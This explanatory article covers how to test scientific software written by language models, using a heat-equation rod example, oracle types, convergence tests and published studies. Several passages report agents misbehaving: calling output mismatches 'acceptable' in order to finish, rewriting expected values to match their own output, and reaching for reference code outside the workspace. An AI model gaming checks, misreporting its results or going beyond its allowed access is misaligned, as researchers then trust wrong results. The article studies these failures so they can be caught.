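# Checking scientific software written by language models with generated unit tests and sampled candidate programs

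## What is tested when a language model writes scientific software

Scientific software is code whose output researchers use as a research result. Examples include a simulation of ocean currents, a script that fits a regression to survey data, and a program that trains a machine-learning model and scores it. Many researchers now get such code from language models, and often the same model also writes the tests. Testing code means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with the correct output. Working out the correct output is easy for a program that sorts a list of names, but for a simulation it can be harder than writing the program.

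### What a coding agent does

A language model on its own produces only text. A coding agent is a language model with tools that let it write a program, run it, read the errors and revise. Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes this process in OpenAI's agent Codex. The user's request goes into the prompt, the text that the model receives. The model then outputs either a reply to the user or a request for an action, such as running a command. The software around the model carries out any requested action, appends the output, including any error messages, to the prompt and queries the model again. This repeats until the model produces a reply with no further request. In an example from Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, a user types "fix the failing tests", and the agent might run the tests, read the error output, search for the relevant files, read them, edit the code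 and run the tests again.

Such a loop needs a rule for when the agent may stop. In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) built a minimal agent to write finite element code, which computes how structures bend and vibrate by dividing them into small pieces. The agent could submit its program only if the latest run had ended with exit code 0, which signals that a program finished without an error. They also prompted the model to write and run tests, but the stopping rule depends only on the exit code. A program that calculates the wrong stress still ends with exit code 0 unless a test in the same run catches the mistake.

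### A unit test for a cooling rod

A unit test is a small program that runs one part of the code on a chosen input and checks the output. A generated test is a unit test that a language model wrote.

A thin rod of length 1 starts with temperature sin(πx) at position x, so it is warmest in the middle, and both ends stay at zero. Its temperature u follows the heat equation,

∂u/∂t = α ∂²u/∂x²,

where α, the diffusivity, sets how fast heat spreads. Here α = 1. Differentiating sin(πx) twice gives −π² sin(πx), which is the same curve times a constant. The temperature profile therefore keeps its shape and only its height shrinks, at the rate απ². The exact solution is

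u(x, t) = e^(−απ²t) sin(πx),

and at the midpoint, at time 0.1, it equals e^(−0.987), or 0.3727.

A program usually gets there by approximation. One common kind of solver cuts the rod into intervals of width Δx and time into steps of length Δt, and at every step replaces each temperature uᵢ by

uᵢ + α (Δt/Δx²) (uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁),

where uᵢ₊₁ and uᵢ₋₁ are the temperatures of the two neighbouring points. With ten intervals and steps of 0.001, a hundred steps give a midpoint value of 0.3739. A unit test for this solver could run it to time 0.1, take the midpoint value, and pass if that value lies within 0.005 of 0.3727. The solver passes.

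### Executability and correctness

Executability means that a program runs to the end and returns a valid output, even if the output is wrong. Correctness means that the program computes what the specification requires.

Suppose the model writes Δt/(2Δx²) where the solver needs Δt/Δx². This mistake is easy to make because a common formula for a first derivative has a 2 in that place. The extra 2 halves the diffusivity. The program still runs to the end and returns a temperature for every point, but the midpoint value is about 0.61, more than 60% too high.

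Nobody would notice the error in a plot, because the curve is smooth and symmetric, is zero at both ends, and decays with time. Apart from a small grid error, the wrong answer is the true temperature of the same rod at time 0.05, so it has every property that the rod's temperature has at all times. The program would pass a unit test that checks only for symmetry, or one that checks only that the rod cools. A wrong program that passes its tests is called a false pass.

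In *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how often generated simulations run but solve a different problem from the one requested. They gave three language models 220 requests for simulations in MOOSE, an open-source platform where an input file lists the terms of the equations, the boundary conditions and the material values. They compared the problem each file described with an expert's version. Depending on the model, 41% to 60% of the files that passed a basic test of whether they ran described the wrong problem, as did 39% to 56% of those that ran to completion. The most common fault was a wrong coefficient, which occurred in 104 of the 180 faulty files that ran.

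Some of these departures might have been harmless, so Song and colleagues also solved a subset of 98 cases. Of the 63 faulty files that allowed a comparison, 56 gave a solution more than 1% away from the reference, compared with 6 of the 48 files with no fault. Most of the faults were therefore real errors. The fault rates should be read with more caution, because OpenAI's models answered with step-by-step reasoning switched off and the models differed widely. In a variant where each model first wrote down the problem it meant to solve, 68% of the runnable files from GPT-6 Sol were faulty and 30% of those from GPT-6.1 Terra. With reasoning on and a very detailed specification, the best model that Hamdi and colleagues tried wrote a correct finite element program in 87.1% of single attempts. The rate of silent errors, where a program runs but is wrong, clearly depends on the model and the task,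 but it was too high to ignore in both studies.

A single wrong term can make a program's result very inaccurate. *AInsteinBench* (2025), a benchmark built on scientific code repositories, describes a program that a model wrote for Cactus, a framework for general relativity simulations. The model followed the framework's conventions and translated the mathematics competently, except in two places. It set one term of a sum to 0 where a limit gives 1, and it left out an absolute value, so some terms were subtracted when they should have been added. The program returned 2.26, while the benchmark value was 80.18.

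Running a program mostly catches coding errors rather than errors in the science. *LQCDMaster* (2026) presents an agent that writes code for lattice quantum chromodynamics, the numerical study of quarks and gluons on a grid. Most of its early mistakes were problems like mismatched array shapes, which static checks, trial runs or automated critique exposed. But several calculations for baryons, the family of particles that includes the proton, passed the syntax checks and trial runs and then gave different results from programs that experts had written. *Can LLMs Solve Science or Just Write Code?* (2026) found something similar in code for quantum solvers. Feedback from running the code helped, mostly in the first five rounds, but did less for deeper errors. Weaker models struggled mainly to write code that runs at all, while for stronger models the main difficulty shifted towards getting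 the science right. If that pattern holds generally, better models will produce fewer crashes, and a larger share of their errors will be ones that only a comparison with the right answer can expose.

Fred Hutch's *Writing scientific code using agents*, a working scientist's account, points out that a web server should keep running whatever input it receives, whereas a data analysis should stop at the first sign of a problem. Coding agents tend to write in the web server's style, silently substituting default values when something is missing. A heat solver written this way might use 0.5 if it couldn't find the diffusivity in its settings file. The program would be more likely to run, but the default would hide the error.

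### Why the right answer is hard to get

The rod example is unusual because a formula gives its answer. Testers call the source of an expected answer an oracle, and the lack of one is the central difficulty in the literature on testing scientific code. *Testing Scientific Software* (Kanewala and Bieman, 2018) reviews 62 studies, all from before 2013, well before language models wrote code. The most obvious obstacle it lists is that people often write scientific programs to find out something nobody knows. Other programs have no single correct output, because the model behind them is itself uncertain, or produce output so complex that only an expert can judge it. Long running times also limit how many tests people can run.

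Even when the exact answer is known, a tester has to decide how much error to allow. The correct rod solver returns 0.3739 and the exact value is 0.3727, so a test for exact equality would fail a correct program. A test with a tolerance of 0.3 would pass the program with half the diffusivity. A sensible tolerance lies between these, but Kanewala and Bieman report that finding one is difficult in programs with complex floating-point arithmetic, where each operation rounds its result. Approximation error can also hide a fault. If a solver used a diffusivity of 0.999, the midpoint value would shift by about 0.0004, less than the error that the coarse grid already causes.

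Plausible errors in scientific software long predate AI. Kanewala and Bieman cite a comparison of several geoscience programs whose results were all reasonable but essentially different. They also mention scientists who thought they had to change their physical model or invent a new algorithm, and later found that the problem was a small fault in the code.

*How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty, 2026) analysed 506 written accounts from a 2025 survey in which researchers, most of them at American universities, described one task they had given to an AI tool and how they had judged the result. Researchers reported running the code in 52.8% of the accounts, but mentioned unit tests or a test suite in only 2.8% and review by a colleague in 2.0%. Their confidence in their own evaluation was not reliably associated with the methods they reported.

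The 2.8% figure probably makes testing practice look worse than it was. O'Brien and colleagues counted a remark like "I tested it" as running the code unless the account clearly referred to a set of tests, and another 7.5% of accounts described comparing the output with an earlier or published result. One respondent made two small data files with obvious answers and ran the code on them, which amounts to a unit test. The survey also dates from the summer of 2025, when most respondents used ChatGPT and very few used a coding agent. An agent that routinely writes tests would raise the number of tests, but those tests might not distinguish 0.61 from 0.3727.

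### Two meanings of "batch sampling"

People who work on generated code use the word "sampling" for two quite different things, and the phrase "batch sampling" can refer to either.

Candidate sampling means drawing several programs, called candidates, from a language model for the same specification so that one can be kept. The candidates can differ because models choose their words partly at random. Five requests for a rod solver might produce four correct candidates and one that uses half the correct diffusivity, and a person or a test then has to choose among them. A common measure is Pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct.

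A small-batch run is a quick trial of a single program on a small sample of its data, stopped early. Someone about to train an image classifier on a million pictures might first load 32 of them, run one training step and stop. If two arrays have incompatible shapes, the program crashes within seconds instead of after hours of preparation. The trial is good evidence that the program runs but poor evidence that it is correct. For example, the rod solver with half the diffusivity would complete its first three time steps without raising an error.

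*AutoReproduce* (Zhao, Sang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of agents that recreates machine-learning experiments from published papers. In its "batch sampling for unit testing", an agent draws small batches of data and runs the program it is working on with them, chiefly to make the code executable. It does not draw many programs and use tests to choose among them. "Unit testing" therefore means something looser here than comparing results with a known answer.

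### The order of the work

The expected answers come first, because someone who has already seen a program print 0.61 may be tempted to accept 0.61 as the standard. From there the work goes as follows:

1. Fix the expected answers, such as 0.3727 for the rod.
2. Write the tests.
3. Check that the tests fail on code with known errors.
4. Get a program to run, starting with a small batch of its data.
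5. Sample several candidates.
6. Choose one.
7. State what its passing the tests has shown.

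## Where the expected answers come from

If no formula gives the expected answer, it has to come from another source, or the test can only check a weaker condition than a match with the full answer.

### The oracle problem

William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" in 1978, according to the standard survey, *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015). Elaine Weyuker's classic paper on the problem, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (1982), calls a program non-testable if it has no oracle, or if working out the right answer is too hard in practice.

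Barr and colleagues define an oracle as a procedure that accepts or rejects a program's inputs and outputs, or in some cases gives no verdict. An oracle is sound if everything it accepts is right, and complete if it accepts everything that is right. For the rod, a check for symmetry is complete but not sound, because it accepts every correct temperature profile and many wrong ones. A check that the midpoint temperature is exactly 0.3727 isn't complete, because it rejects the correct solver's 0.3739.

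The easiest oracle to obtain is what Barr and colleagues call the implicit oracle. It treats a crash as a fault, which is nearly always right whatever the program is for. A trial run without further checks uses only this oracle, so it tests whether the program runs. Checking that its results are correct requires knowledge of the particular problem.

### Exact and manufactured solutions

A tester can run the program on a special case that has an exact solution and compare the results. This catches wrong coefficients, signs and units. The solver with half the diffusivity returns 0.61 instead of 0.3727, so it fails under any sensible tolerance.

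However, the simple inputs used in special cases can hide errors. With α = 1, a solver that left α out of its update, or squared it, would return the same 0.3739 as a correct one. Setting α = 2 and stopping at time 0.05 keeps the exact answer at 0.3727 but exposes both mistakes, because the solver without α returns about 0.61 and the one with α² returns about 0.14. Neither run tests the code for an insulated end or for diffusivity that varies along the rod.

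A manufactured solution gets around the shortage of formulas by starting from the answer. The tester chooses any smooth function and works out what heat source would make it a solution. Suppose the chosen temperature is e^(−t) sin(πx), which cools more slowly than the real rod. Putting it into the heat equation leaves a remainder,

s(x, t) = ∂u/∂t − α ∂²u/∂x² = (απ² − 1) e^(−t) sin(πx),

and this is the heat that the source must supply. The tester adds Δt·s to the solver's update at every step and compares the result with the chosen function. At the midpoint at time 0.1 the answer should be e^(−0.1), or 0.905. The solver with half the diffusivity gives about 1.3, because it receives heat meant for a faster-cooling rod.

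The same method works for a varying diffusivity or a nonlinear equation. The program must be able to take a source term, and the test covers only the code that the chosen function exercises. This function is zero at both ends, for example, so a solver that ignored a nonzero end temperature would still pass. Manufactured solutions also can't show whether the equation is right for the physical problem.

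### Reference implementations and published values

A reference implementation is a trusted program that does the same computation as the one being tested. The tester runs both on the same input and compares their outputs, even for realistic runs where no formula gives the answer. If no such program exists, someone can write one. A scientist writing for Fred Hutch often codes part of a model in a very slow but obviously correct way, with plain nested loops, and uses its output to test the fast version. For a data pipeline, the scientist writes a readable program for a small subset of the data, checks it carefully, and requires the pipeline to reproduce its results.

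The comparison can't reveal an error that both programs contain. If a slow rod solver also used 2Δx² in place of Δx², both programs would return 0.61. Barr and colleagues therefore require the versions to be independent. They also describe using several versions and taking a vote, which helps only if the versions don't tend to contain the same error.

Published values provide expected answers that don't come from the program being tested. The tester recreates the conditions of a published calculation or measurement and compares the program's result with the printed number. This can catch a misread equation if the original scientists read it correctly, but the comparison is limited by what they printed. If a paper gave the rod's temperature as 0.37, a solver with a diffusivity 2% too high would match both digits. A mismatch is also hard to interpret, since the paper may leave out a setting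 or contain an error.

### Conservation laws and metamorphic tests

Some tests check a property of the answer instead of its value. If both ends of the rod are insulated, no heat can leave, so the total heat must stay constant. A test can add up the temperatures, giving the two end points half weight, and compare the sum before and after the run. This catches a leaking boundary or a mistyped weight in the update formula. It doesn't catch the halved diffusivity, which slows the flow of heat but doesn't change the total. Tests for symmetry and steady cooling don't catch it either.

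A stricter heat-balance test detects the faulty solver. When the ends of the rod stay at zero temperature, heat flows out of each end at a rate of α times the temperature slope there. A test can calculate this outflow using the α in the specification and compare it with the heat the rod has lost. With the faulty solver, the rod loses only half as much heat as the slopes imply.

Data analyses also have known quantities that can serve as checks, much as conserved quantities do. The Fred Hutch author reads the papers that describe a dataset, notes facts such as how many sequences the pipeline should produce and how many mutations each can have, and makes the pipeline stop if its results don't match.

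Metamorphic tests compare the outputs of two or more runs whose inputs are related. Barr and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates eˣ. Its results for 0.3 and −0.3 must multiply to 1, and the tester can check this without knowing the correct value of either. An incorrect program can also pass this test, such as one that returns 1 for every input.

For the rod, doubling the starting temperatures should double the result, and doubling α while halving the time should leave it unchanged. The solver with half the diffusivity passes both tests. It solves the heat equation correctly for a different material, so it satisfies every relation that holds for all materials. Metamorphic tests are better at catching a program that mishandles its inputs, such as the solver that silently falls back on a default diffusivity of 0.5. It would return about 0.61 for α = 1 at time 0.1 and about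 0.78 for α = 2 at time 0.05, but the two results should be equal.

Barr and colleagues regard finding good relations automatically as the biggest challenge in metamorphic testing.

### The observed order of convergence

A finer grid should give a smaller error, and theory predicts how much smaller. For the rod solver, expanding the neighbouring temperatures in a Taylor series gives

(uᵢ₊₁ − 2uᵢ + uᵢ₋₁)/Δx² = ∂²u/∂x² + (Δx²/12) ∂⁴u/∂x⁴ + …

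so the error from the spacing is proportional to Δx². The error from the time step is proportional to Δt. If the tester halves Δx and quarters Δt, both errors should fall by a factor of four.

In general, when the error E behaves like C·Δxᵖ, halving the spacing divides it by 2ᵖ. Taking the base-2 logarithm gives the observed order of convergence:

p = log₂( E(Δx) / E(Δx/2) ).

The results for the midpoint at time 0.1, where the exact value is 0.372708, are:

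| Intervals | Time step | Correct solver | Error | Half the diffusivity | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.001 | 0.373928 | 0.001220 | 0.612237 | 0.239529 |
| 20 | 0.00025 | 0.373011 | 0.000303 | 0.610932 | 0.238224 |
| 40 | 0.0000625 | 0.372784 | 0.000076 | 0.610606 | 0.237899 |

The correct solver's observed order is 2.01 for the first halving of the grid spacing and 2.00 for the second. The solver with half the diffusivity has an observed order of about 0.01, because refining the grid barely changes its error.

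The test can also catch mistakes that a single comparison would miss. Suppose the end at x = 0 is insulated, the other end stays at zero, and the starting temperature is cos(πx/2). The exact solution is e^(−απ²t/4) cos(πx/2), which at the insulated end at time 0.4 is again 0.3727. Insulation means that the temperature slope at x = 0 is zero. The obvious way to code this is to set u₀ = u₁, a one-sided difference. But

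(u₁ − u₀)/Δx = ∂u/∂x + (Δx/2) ∂²u/∂x² + …

so making the left side zero leaves a slope error proportional to Δx. In effect, the insulation sits half an interval inside the rod. The better way is to imagine an extra point beyond the end and set u₋₁ = u₁. The difference is then centred on the end, and the error in the slope is proportional to Δx².

Going from 10 to 20 intervals, the centred version's error falls from 0.000303 to 0.000076, which gives an observed order of 2.00. The one-sided version's error falls from 0.0474 to 0.0234, which gives an order of 1.02. One line of code at the boundary has reduced the order of the whole solver from two to one. With 100 intervals the one-sided version's error would be about 0.0046, so it would pass a test with a tolerance of 0.005 even though its observed order would still be one.

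The test can give misleading results in two ways. If the tester halves Δx but leaves Δt at 0.001, the correct solver's error goes from +0.00122 to −0.00106, and the observed order is a meaningless 0.2. When a problem has no exact solution, testers often compare three grids with each other and take the logarithm of the ratio of successive differences. This gives an order of 2.00 for the solver with half the diffusivity, even though that solver converges to the wrong answer.

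### Choosing a tolerance

A tolerance has to be larger than the error of a correct program and smaller than the effect of the faults that matter. Refining the grid gives an estimate of the correct program's error. If the error is proportional to Δx², halving the grid spacing changes the result by three quarters of the coarse grid's error. The correct solver's results with 10 and 20 intervals differ by 0.000917, which implies a coarse-grid error of 0.00122. This estimate agrees with the true error, although it was calculated without the exact solution.

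Deliberately changing an input shows how much a fault would affect the result. Lowering the diffusivity by 1% raises the midpoint temperature by about 0.0037, so a solver with that error would narrowly pass a test with 10 intervals and a tolerance of 0.005. With 40 intervals, the tolerance can be tightened to 0.0002. The correct solver still passes safely, but a solver whose diffusivity is wrong by as little as 0.1% fails. The tighter tolerance alone can justify the finer grid's extra running time.

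Two programs that do the same arithmetic on the same data differ only by rounding, so the tolerance can be tiny. If the programs use different methods, the tolerance must also allow for the approximation error of both. Either way, the tolerance should be fixed before anyone sees the result, or someone may loosen it until the program passes.

### Testing random output

Many simulations use random numbers, so two correct runs give different answers. A tester can fix the seed, the number that starts the random generator, so that every run repeats the same sequence, and then require identical output. This suits small changes to an existing program, but a correct rewrite that draws its random numbers in a different order would fail the test.

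The alternative is a statistical test. The rod's midpoint temperature is also the average score of many random walkers that start at the midpoint. A walker that reaches an end scores 0, and the others score sin(πx) at their final position x. Individual scores at time 0.1 have a standard deviation of about 0.42, so the average over 10,000 walkers has a standard error of 0.42/√10,000, or 0.0042. A test with a tolerance of three standard errors, about 0.013, easily rejects 0.61. Detecting a 1% error in the diffusivity would take hundreds of thousands of walkers. A correct program also fails this test by chance about 0.3% of the time, so a suite of a hundred such tests would fail in nearly a quarter of its runs even if the program were correct. Barr and colleagues describe a metamorphic version, in which a statistical test decides whether the outputs of related runs are consistent with each other.

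A program's averages can match the expected ones while other parts of its output are wrong. Li, Rubinsteyn and colleagues report an example in *Scientific computing in the age of agentic AI*. A coding agent rewrote bayesm, an R package for Bayesian statistics, in the faster language Rust. The package returns random draws that show how probable different values of an unknown parameter are, given the data. The rewrite passed if each average it was tested on lay within 0.25 standard deviations of the original's. An agent then added new sampling methods, one of which met this criterion even though its draws for another parameter, a covariance, were biased.

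Simulation-based calibration exposed the bias. The tester draws a "true" parameter value from the model's prior distribution, simulates data using that value, runs the sampler on the data, and records where the true value ranks among the sampler's draws. The tester repeats this many times. If the sampler is correct, every rank is equally likely. The ranks for the covariance parameter were skewed, and became consistent with an even spread after the fault was fixed.

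The new methods also inverted a scale, so parameters that needed large steps got small ones. The first test model didn't reveal this because all its parameters had about the same spread. A second model, in which one parameter's spread was about nine times that of the others, failed to converge. Similarly, no test with α = 1 can find the missing α in the rod solver.

### Lattice calculations compared with expert programs

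*LQCDMaster* (July 2026) used an unusually strict oracle for its lattice quantum chromodynamics agent. For each of 70 calculations, it compared the output of the agent's script with the output of a program experts had written by hand, using the same data. All 70 scripts ran to the end; 63 agreed with the expert version to about one part in a trillion, three differed only by an overall sign, and four were wrong.

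The four failures were the baryon calculations that the earlier checks had missed, and all were of one type. The three sign differences are harder to classify. The paper attributes them to conventions, so whether such a program is correct depends on whether the specification fixed the sign.

With a different language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 56 of the 70 calculations matched, and the errors were distributed differently. For baryon calculations of the difficult type, matches rose from 10 to 13 of 15. For the corresponding calculations for mesons, particles made of a quark and an antiquark, they fell from 13 to 7 of 13. A team that had used the first run to decide which calculations needed an expert reference would have checked the wrong ones for DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

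References of this kind take a long time to write. The paper estimates that one of the difficult baryon calculations takes an expert 8 hours, compared with 10.9 minutes for the agent. Writing a reference for every new program would cancel the time saved, so the approach makes most sense when one reference can be used to check many later versions. The agent also calculated a quantity that nobody had calculated before. Its result agreed with that of an independently written program within statistical uncertainties, a much looser match than in the main benchmark.

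### Eight projects in OpenAI's field report

The bayesm rewrite is one of eight projects that Li and colleagues collected in a field report, which OpenAI published in July 2026. In most of them, agents rewrote or sped up existing software for biology. The expected answers came from these sources:

| Project | Task | Source of the expected answers |
|---|---|---|
| MHCflurry | Move an immunology model to a new machine-learning library | The old version's predictions for 315 test cases |
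| rustar-aligner | Rewrite STAR, which matches RNA fragments to a genome | STAR's output on 10,000 yeast fragments |
| RustQC | Merge 15 quality-control tools into one | The original tools' output on real sequencing data |
| HelixForge | Insert known mutations into sequencing data | The requested mutations, and an older tool run with the same seeds |
| hifiasm | Speed up a program that assembles genomes | The order of DNA fragments in synthetic data and in the original program's result |
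| cyvcf2 | Modernise how a file-reading library is built and released | The existing tests, written by people |
| bayesm | Rewrite a statistics package | The original package's averages, and later simulated data |
| HI.SIM | Speed up a simulator of DNA sequencing | The original program's output, byte for byte |

People chose and judged the standard in seven of the projects. In HI.SIM, the agent itself built the test cases and checks. That was probably the safest project in which to delegate this work, because a byte-for-byte comparison leaves nothing to interpret and the expected answers still came from a program that people had written.

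Several contributors found that agents judged small differences poorly. In RustQC, the agent usually noticed where its output differed from the original, but tended to call the differences "acceptable" so that it could finish. The human contributor relied on an automated comparison that flagged any changed value, column or file name.

Even a good reference can reveal errors only in the outputs that someone compares with it. The rustar-aligner team compared five properties of each matched fragment with STAR's output and found more than 99.8% agreement. Running the program inside a full analysis pipeline then revealed further errors. One of them doubled the reported average quality of the data, which the comparison had missed because quality wasn't among the five properties.

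The test can also be wrong. A check in HelixForge failed because of how the check itself thinned out the data, and the agent responded by changing the main program. A failed test is therefore a reason to check both the test and the program.

The report is weaker evidence on how well agents perform. Its lead authors work at OpenAI, the contributors described their own projects after the fact, and nobody independently reproduced all the results. Nearly all the main projects also had an existing program to copy. Testing was harder without one, as with kuva, a new plotting library in the report, where a person had to look at more than 900 plots.

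### Defending an expected value

A test that expects 0.3727 looks the same whether the number came from the exact solution, from a trusted solver, from the program under test or from a language model's memory. Mughal and Bilal (2026), in *LLM-Based Test Oracles*, argue that the first thing to ask about such a test is what one would point to in defending its verdict. Their review of 83 studies sorts oracles by the answer:

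- a description of the intended behaviour, such as an equation or a manual (35 studies)
- the current code or its existing tests (17)
- the model's own knowledge (17)
- criteria that a person supplies (7)
- a separate implementation (5)
- an earlier version of the program (2)

Crashes and malformed output, a seventh category, were never the main source of expected answers. The order of trust that Mughal and Bilal propose rests on a conceptual argument rather than measured error rates, and they accept that a well-tested reference program can be a better guide than a faulty specification. The source of an answer still matters in practice. A tester can recompute 0.3727 from the heat equation, but has no derivation to check if the number came from a model's memory. If it came from running the code under test, it will share any error in that code.

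Only one of the 83 studies in the review dealt with scientific or numerical software, but the review's most frequently reported correctness problem is the one the rod illustrates. Tests were too weak to catch the faults they should in 38 studies, and so strict that they rejected correct behaviour in 11.

A simple precaution is to record the source of each expected value beside it. For the rod test, the source would be the formula e^(−απ²t) with the values of α and t, or the name and version of the reference program. A reviewer can then check the expected value without reading the solver.

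## Having the agent write the tests: one agent or two

A coding agent can write its tests before or after the program, or a second agent can write them. These arrangements differ mainly in what the test writer has read before it chooses an expected answer.

### Four arrangements

| Arrangement | Specification | Source code | Coder's reasoning | Program's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tests before code | Yes | No | No | No |
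| Tests after code, in a new session | Usually | Yes | No | If it runs the program |
| One agent, code first, in one session | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Separate tester | Yes | No | No | Yes |

An agent that writes the rod's tests before the program has only the heat equation, the starting temperatures and α = 1, so it has to calculate the expected value, 0.3727, from those. This prevents it from copying a mistake from the program into the tests. But if it calculates the expected value incorrectly, it may later change a correct program to match that value.

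When a user asks for a program first and then for tests, the agent's prompt already contains the program, the reasoning behind it and the output of every run. If the program has printed 0.61, that number is in the prompt when the agent writes down what the midpoint temperature should be. A new session removes the reasoning, but if the user pastes in the program, the prompt contains the formulas again.

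A separate tester is a second agent with its own conversation history. It writes tests from the specification and can run the program without reading the source code. Because it sees the output, it should write down its expected values before the first run.

### How errors in the code get into the tests

A language model chooses each word based on everything in its prompt, and it tends to treat code in the prompt as evidence of what the program is meant to do. Suppose a test writer checks a single step of the rod solver, with ten intervals and a time step of 0.001. The midpoint starts at 1 and its neighbours at 0.9511, so the correct formula gives 0.9902. If the test writer copies the formula from the faulty code, including its extra 2, the test expects 0.9951. The faulty program passes this test, and the test fails if someone later repairs the program.

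Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *On the risk of coding before testing*, measured how seeing faulty code affects the tests a model writes. They had five language models write programs for ordinary Python exercises and kept the programs that ran but gave some wrong outputs. They then asked the model that wrote each program to write tests for it, varying what the model could see. A test suite counted as detecting the fault only if a test failed on the faulty program and passed on a correct one. Suites written from the task description alone detected about 25% of the faults, and suites written after the faulty code detected about 14%.

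Suites written from both the code and the task description detected only 1.9 percentage points more of the faults than suites written from the code alone, so the models relied mainly on the code once they had it. The gap also remained when the researchers had the models reason step by step or question their own tests.

When the model had read the code, its tests often used inputs on which the faulty and correct programs differ. Suites written from the description alone often reached the fault less frequently but still detected it more often. Reading the code probably helps a model find a revealing input, but then leads it to write down the wrong expected output.

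The detection rates are low partly because Konstantinou and colleagues discarded the easy faults, so the differences between the rates are more informative than the rates themselves. Still, a model that had never seen the faulty code missed three quarters of the faults, so hiding the code isn't enough to make a model a good tester.

The same effect occurs with real bugs. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code*, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026) had 11 models write tests for 318 methods from open-source Java projects, given either the buggy or the repaired version of each method. Giving the models the buggy version instead of the repaired one raised the share of tests that passed on the buggy code and failed on the repaired code from 0.46% to 3.84%, and lowered the share that exposed the bug from 8.51% to 2.98%.

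Models that wrote a larger share of bug-finding tests when shown correct code also tended to write a larger share of bug-confirming tests when shown buggy code, with a correlation of 0.72. This may be because a model that understands code well is also better at working out what faulty code does, and then takes that behavior as intended.

As a remedy, Zhao, Zhou and Cohen had a model write a short description of what the method should do, then gave the test writer that description instead of the code. The share of tests that found the bug rose from 2.98% to 4.50%, and the share that confirmed the bug fell from 3.84% to 2.69%. Giving the test writer both the description and the code changed little. A description derived from faulty code can still contain the same fault. Scientific programmers usually have an equation or a methods section that was written before the program, and they can give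 the test writer that instead of the code.

### The finite element study

Hamdi and colleagues studied agents that write and check scientific code themselves, extending *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simpler problems. Each of the 33 tasks in *FEM-Bench* centers on one Python function and includes a detailed written specification, a reference implementation and a set of programs known to be wrong. The model receives the specification and sometimes a few helper functions. The best model at writing these functions, Gemini 3 Pro, solved 26 of the 33 tasks in all five attempts, which left limited room to measure better models.

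The newer study has 17 harder tasks, on topics including metal that deforms permanently, rubber-like solids, bending plates, material that separates along an interface, and vibrating structures. Some tasks repeat a problem with fewer helper functions, so the 17 tasks cover 11 distinct problems. The researchers ran each program on a fixed set of inputs that the model hadn't seen and counted it as correct only if every output matched that of the reference implementation.

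Fifteen models attempted every task five times, each time in a single reply and without running any code. Six of them also worked as agents in two set-ups, again with five trials per task. SimpleAgent, the minimal agent whose stopping rule depends on the exit code, can run Python or submit its answer, and has no internet access. OpenHands is an open-source coding agent that has a file editor, a command line and a web browser, and can delegate work to other agents. Both were limited to two million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), 200 steps and two hours per run.

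The table gives the percentage of correct programs.

| Model | Single reply | SimpleAgent | OpenHands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.8 | 85.9 | 84.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.2 | 75.3 | 82.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 54.1 | 57.6 | 56.5 |
| Kimi K3 | 62.4 | 72.9 | 52.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 57.6 | 60.0 | 57.6 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 32.9 | 65.9 | 44.7 |

Running and revising code helped in most cases, but the gains varied widely. DeepSeek V4 Flash doubled its score with SimpleAgent, while GPT-5.6 Luna gained only a few points. Most of the improvement came on tasks the model had already solved at least once in a single reply. Consistency was harder to achieve. Claude Opus 5 with OpenHands had the best Pass^3, the probability that three independent attempts are all correct, at 78.8%.

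Some scores fell. Kimi K3 solved one version of the interface problem in all five single replies, then used up its token budget in all five OpenHands runs without submitting anything. Of the 510 OpenHands runs, 85 ended without a submission, compared with 9 of the 510 SimpleAgent runs. On one vibration task, GPT-5.6 Luna went from five correct single replies to five wrong OpenHands submissions, even though it completed all five within the budget.

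The OpenHands scores are also slightly in doubt because it is unclear where the agents got their information. In preliminary runs, some agents tried to find the reference code outside their workspace, so the researchers sealed off the workspace. But the agents still had internet access, and some downloaded files from the benchmark's public repository, which held the tasks from the earlier study.

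### Six ways in which self-checks failed

The agents submitted 926 programs, and 249 of them were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues examined the logs of these 249 runs to find out why the agents' own checks had missed the errors. All of these agents had done some checking. Three language models labelled each log independently, and a fourth decided the 145 cases in which their labels differed. A run could receive several labels.

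The labels are therefore judgements, and the three judges agreed more on some than on others. Their agreement, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement, ranged from 0.55 for ineffective assertions to 0.88 for late edits. It was between 0.6 and 0.7 for the two most common labels, so the small difference between those labels' counts means little.

Poor coverage was the most common failure, with 182 cases (73.1%). The agent left out shapes, loads or outputs that the specification covered. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tested a solver for three-dimensional vibrations only on a unit cube aligned with the coordinate axes. The solver passed, then failed the evaluator's test on a distorted mesh. Such a cube hides geometric errors much as α = 1 hides a missing diffusivity in the rod solver.

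In 175 cases (70.3%), the agent relied on generic checks, which many wrong programs also pass. GLM-5.2, working on the same vibration problem, confirmed that its stiffness matrix, the table that relates forces to displacements, was symmetric. It also checked how the structure responded to rigid motion and whether a geometric factor was right for the unit cube. It treated these results as confirmation of the whole formulation, but this solver failed on the distorted mesh as well. Poor coverage and generic checks occurred together in 137 cases.

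The code and its tests shared an error in 71 cases (28.5%). In a task about metal that hardens as it deforms, Kimi K3 misread a material parameter and used the same misreading to calculate the expected results in its tests. All its tests passed, but four of the evaluator's five checks failed. Shared errors appeared in 16 of Kimi K3's 37 wrong submissions and 11 of GPT-5.6 Luna's 68.

In 30 cases (12.0%), a check disagreed with the program and the agent changed the check or explained the disagreement away. For example, Kimi K3 wrote a correct expected stress for another metal-hardening task. When its program gave a different value, the model replaced the expected stress with a calculation that reproduced the program's output. The revised tests passed, but the unchanged program failed three of the evaluator's five checks. Kimi K3 changed a check or explained away a disagreement in 10 of its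 37 wrong submissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol did so in none of its 26.

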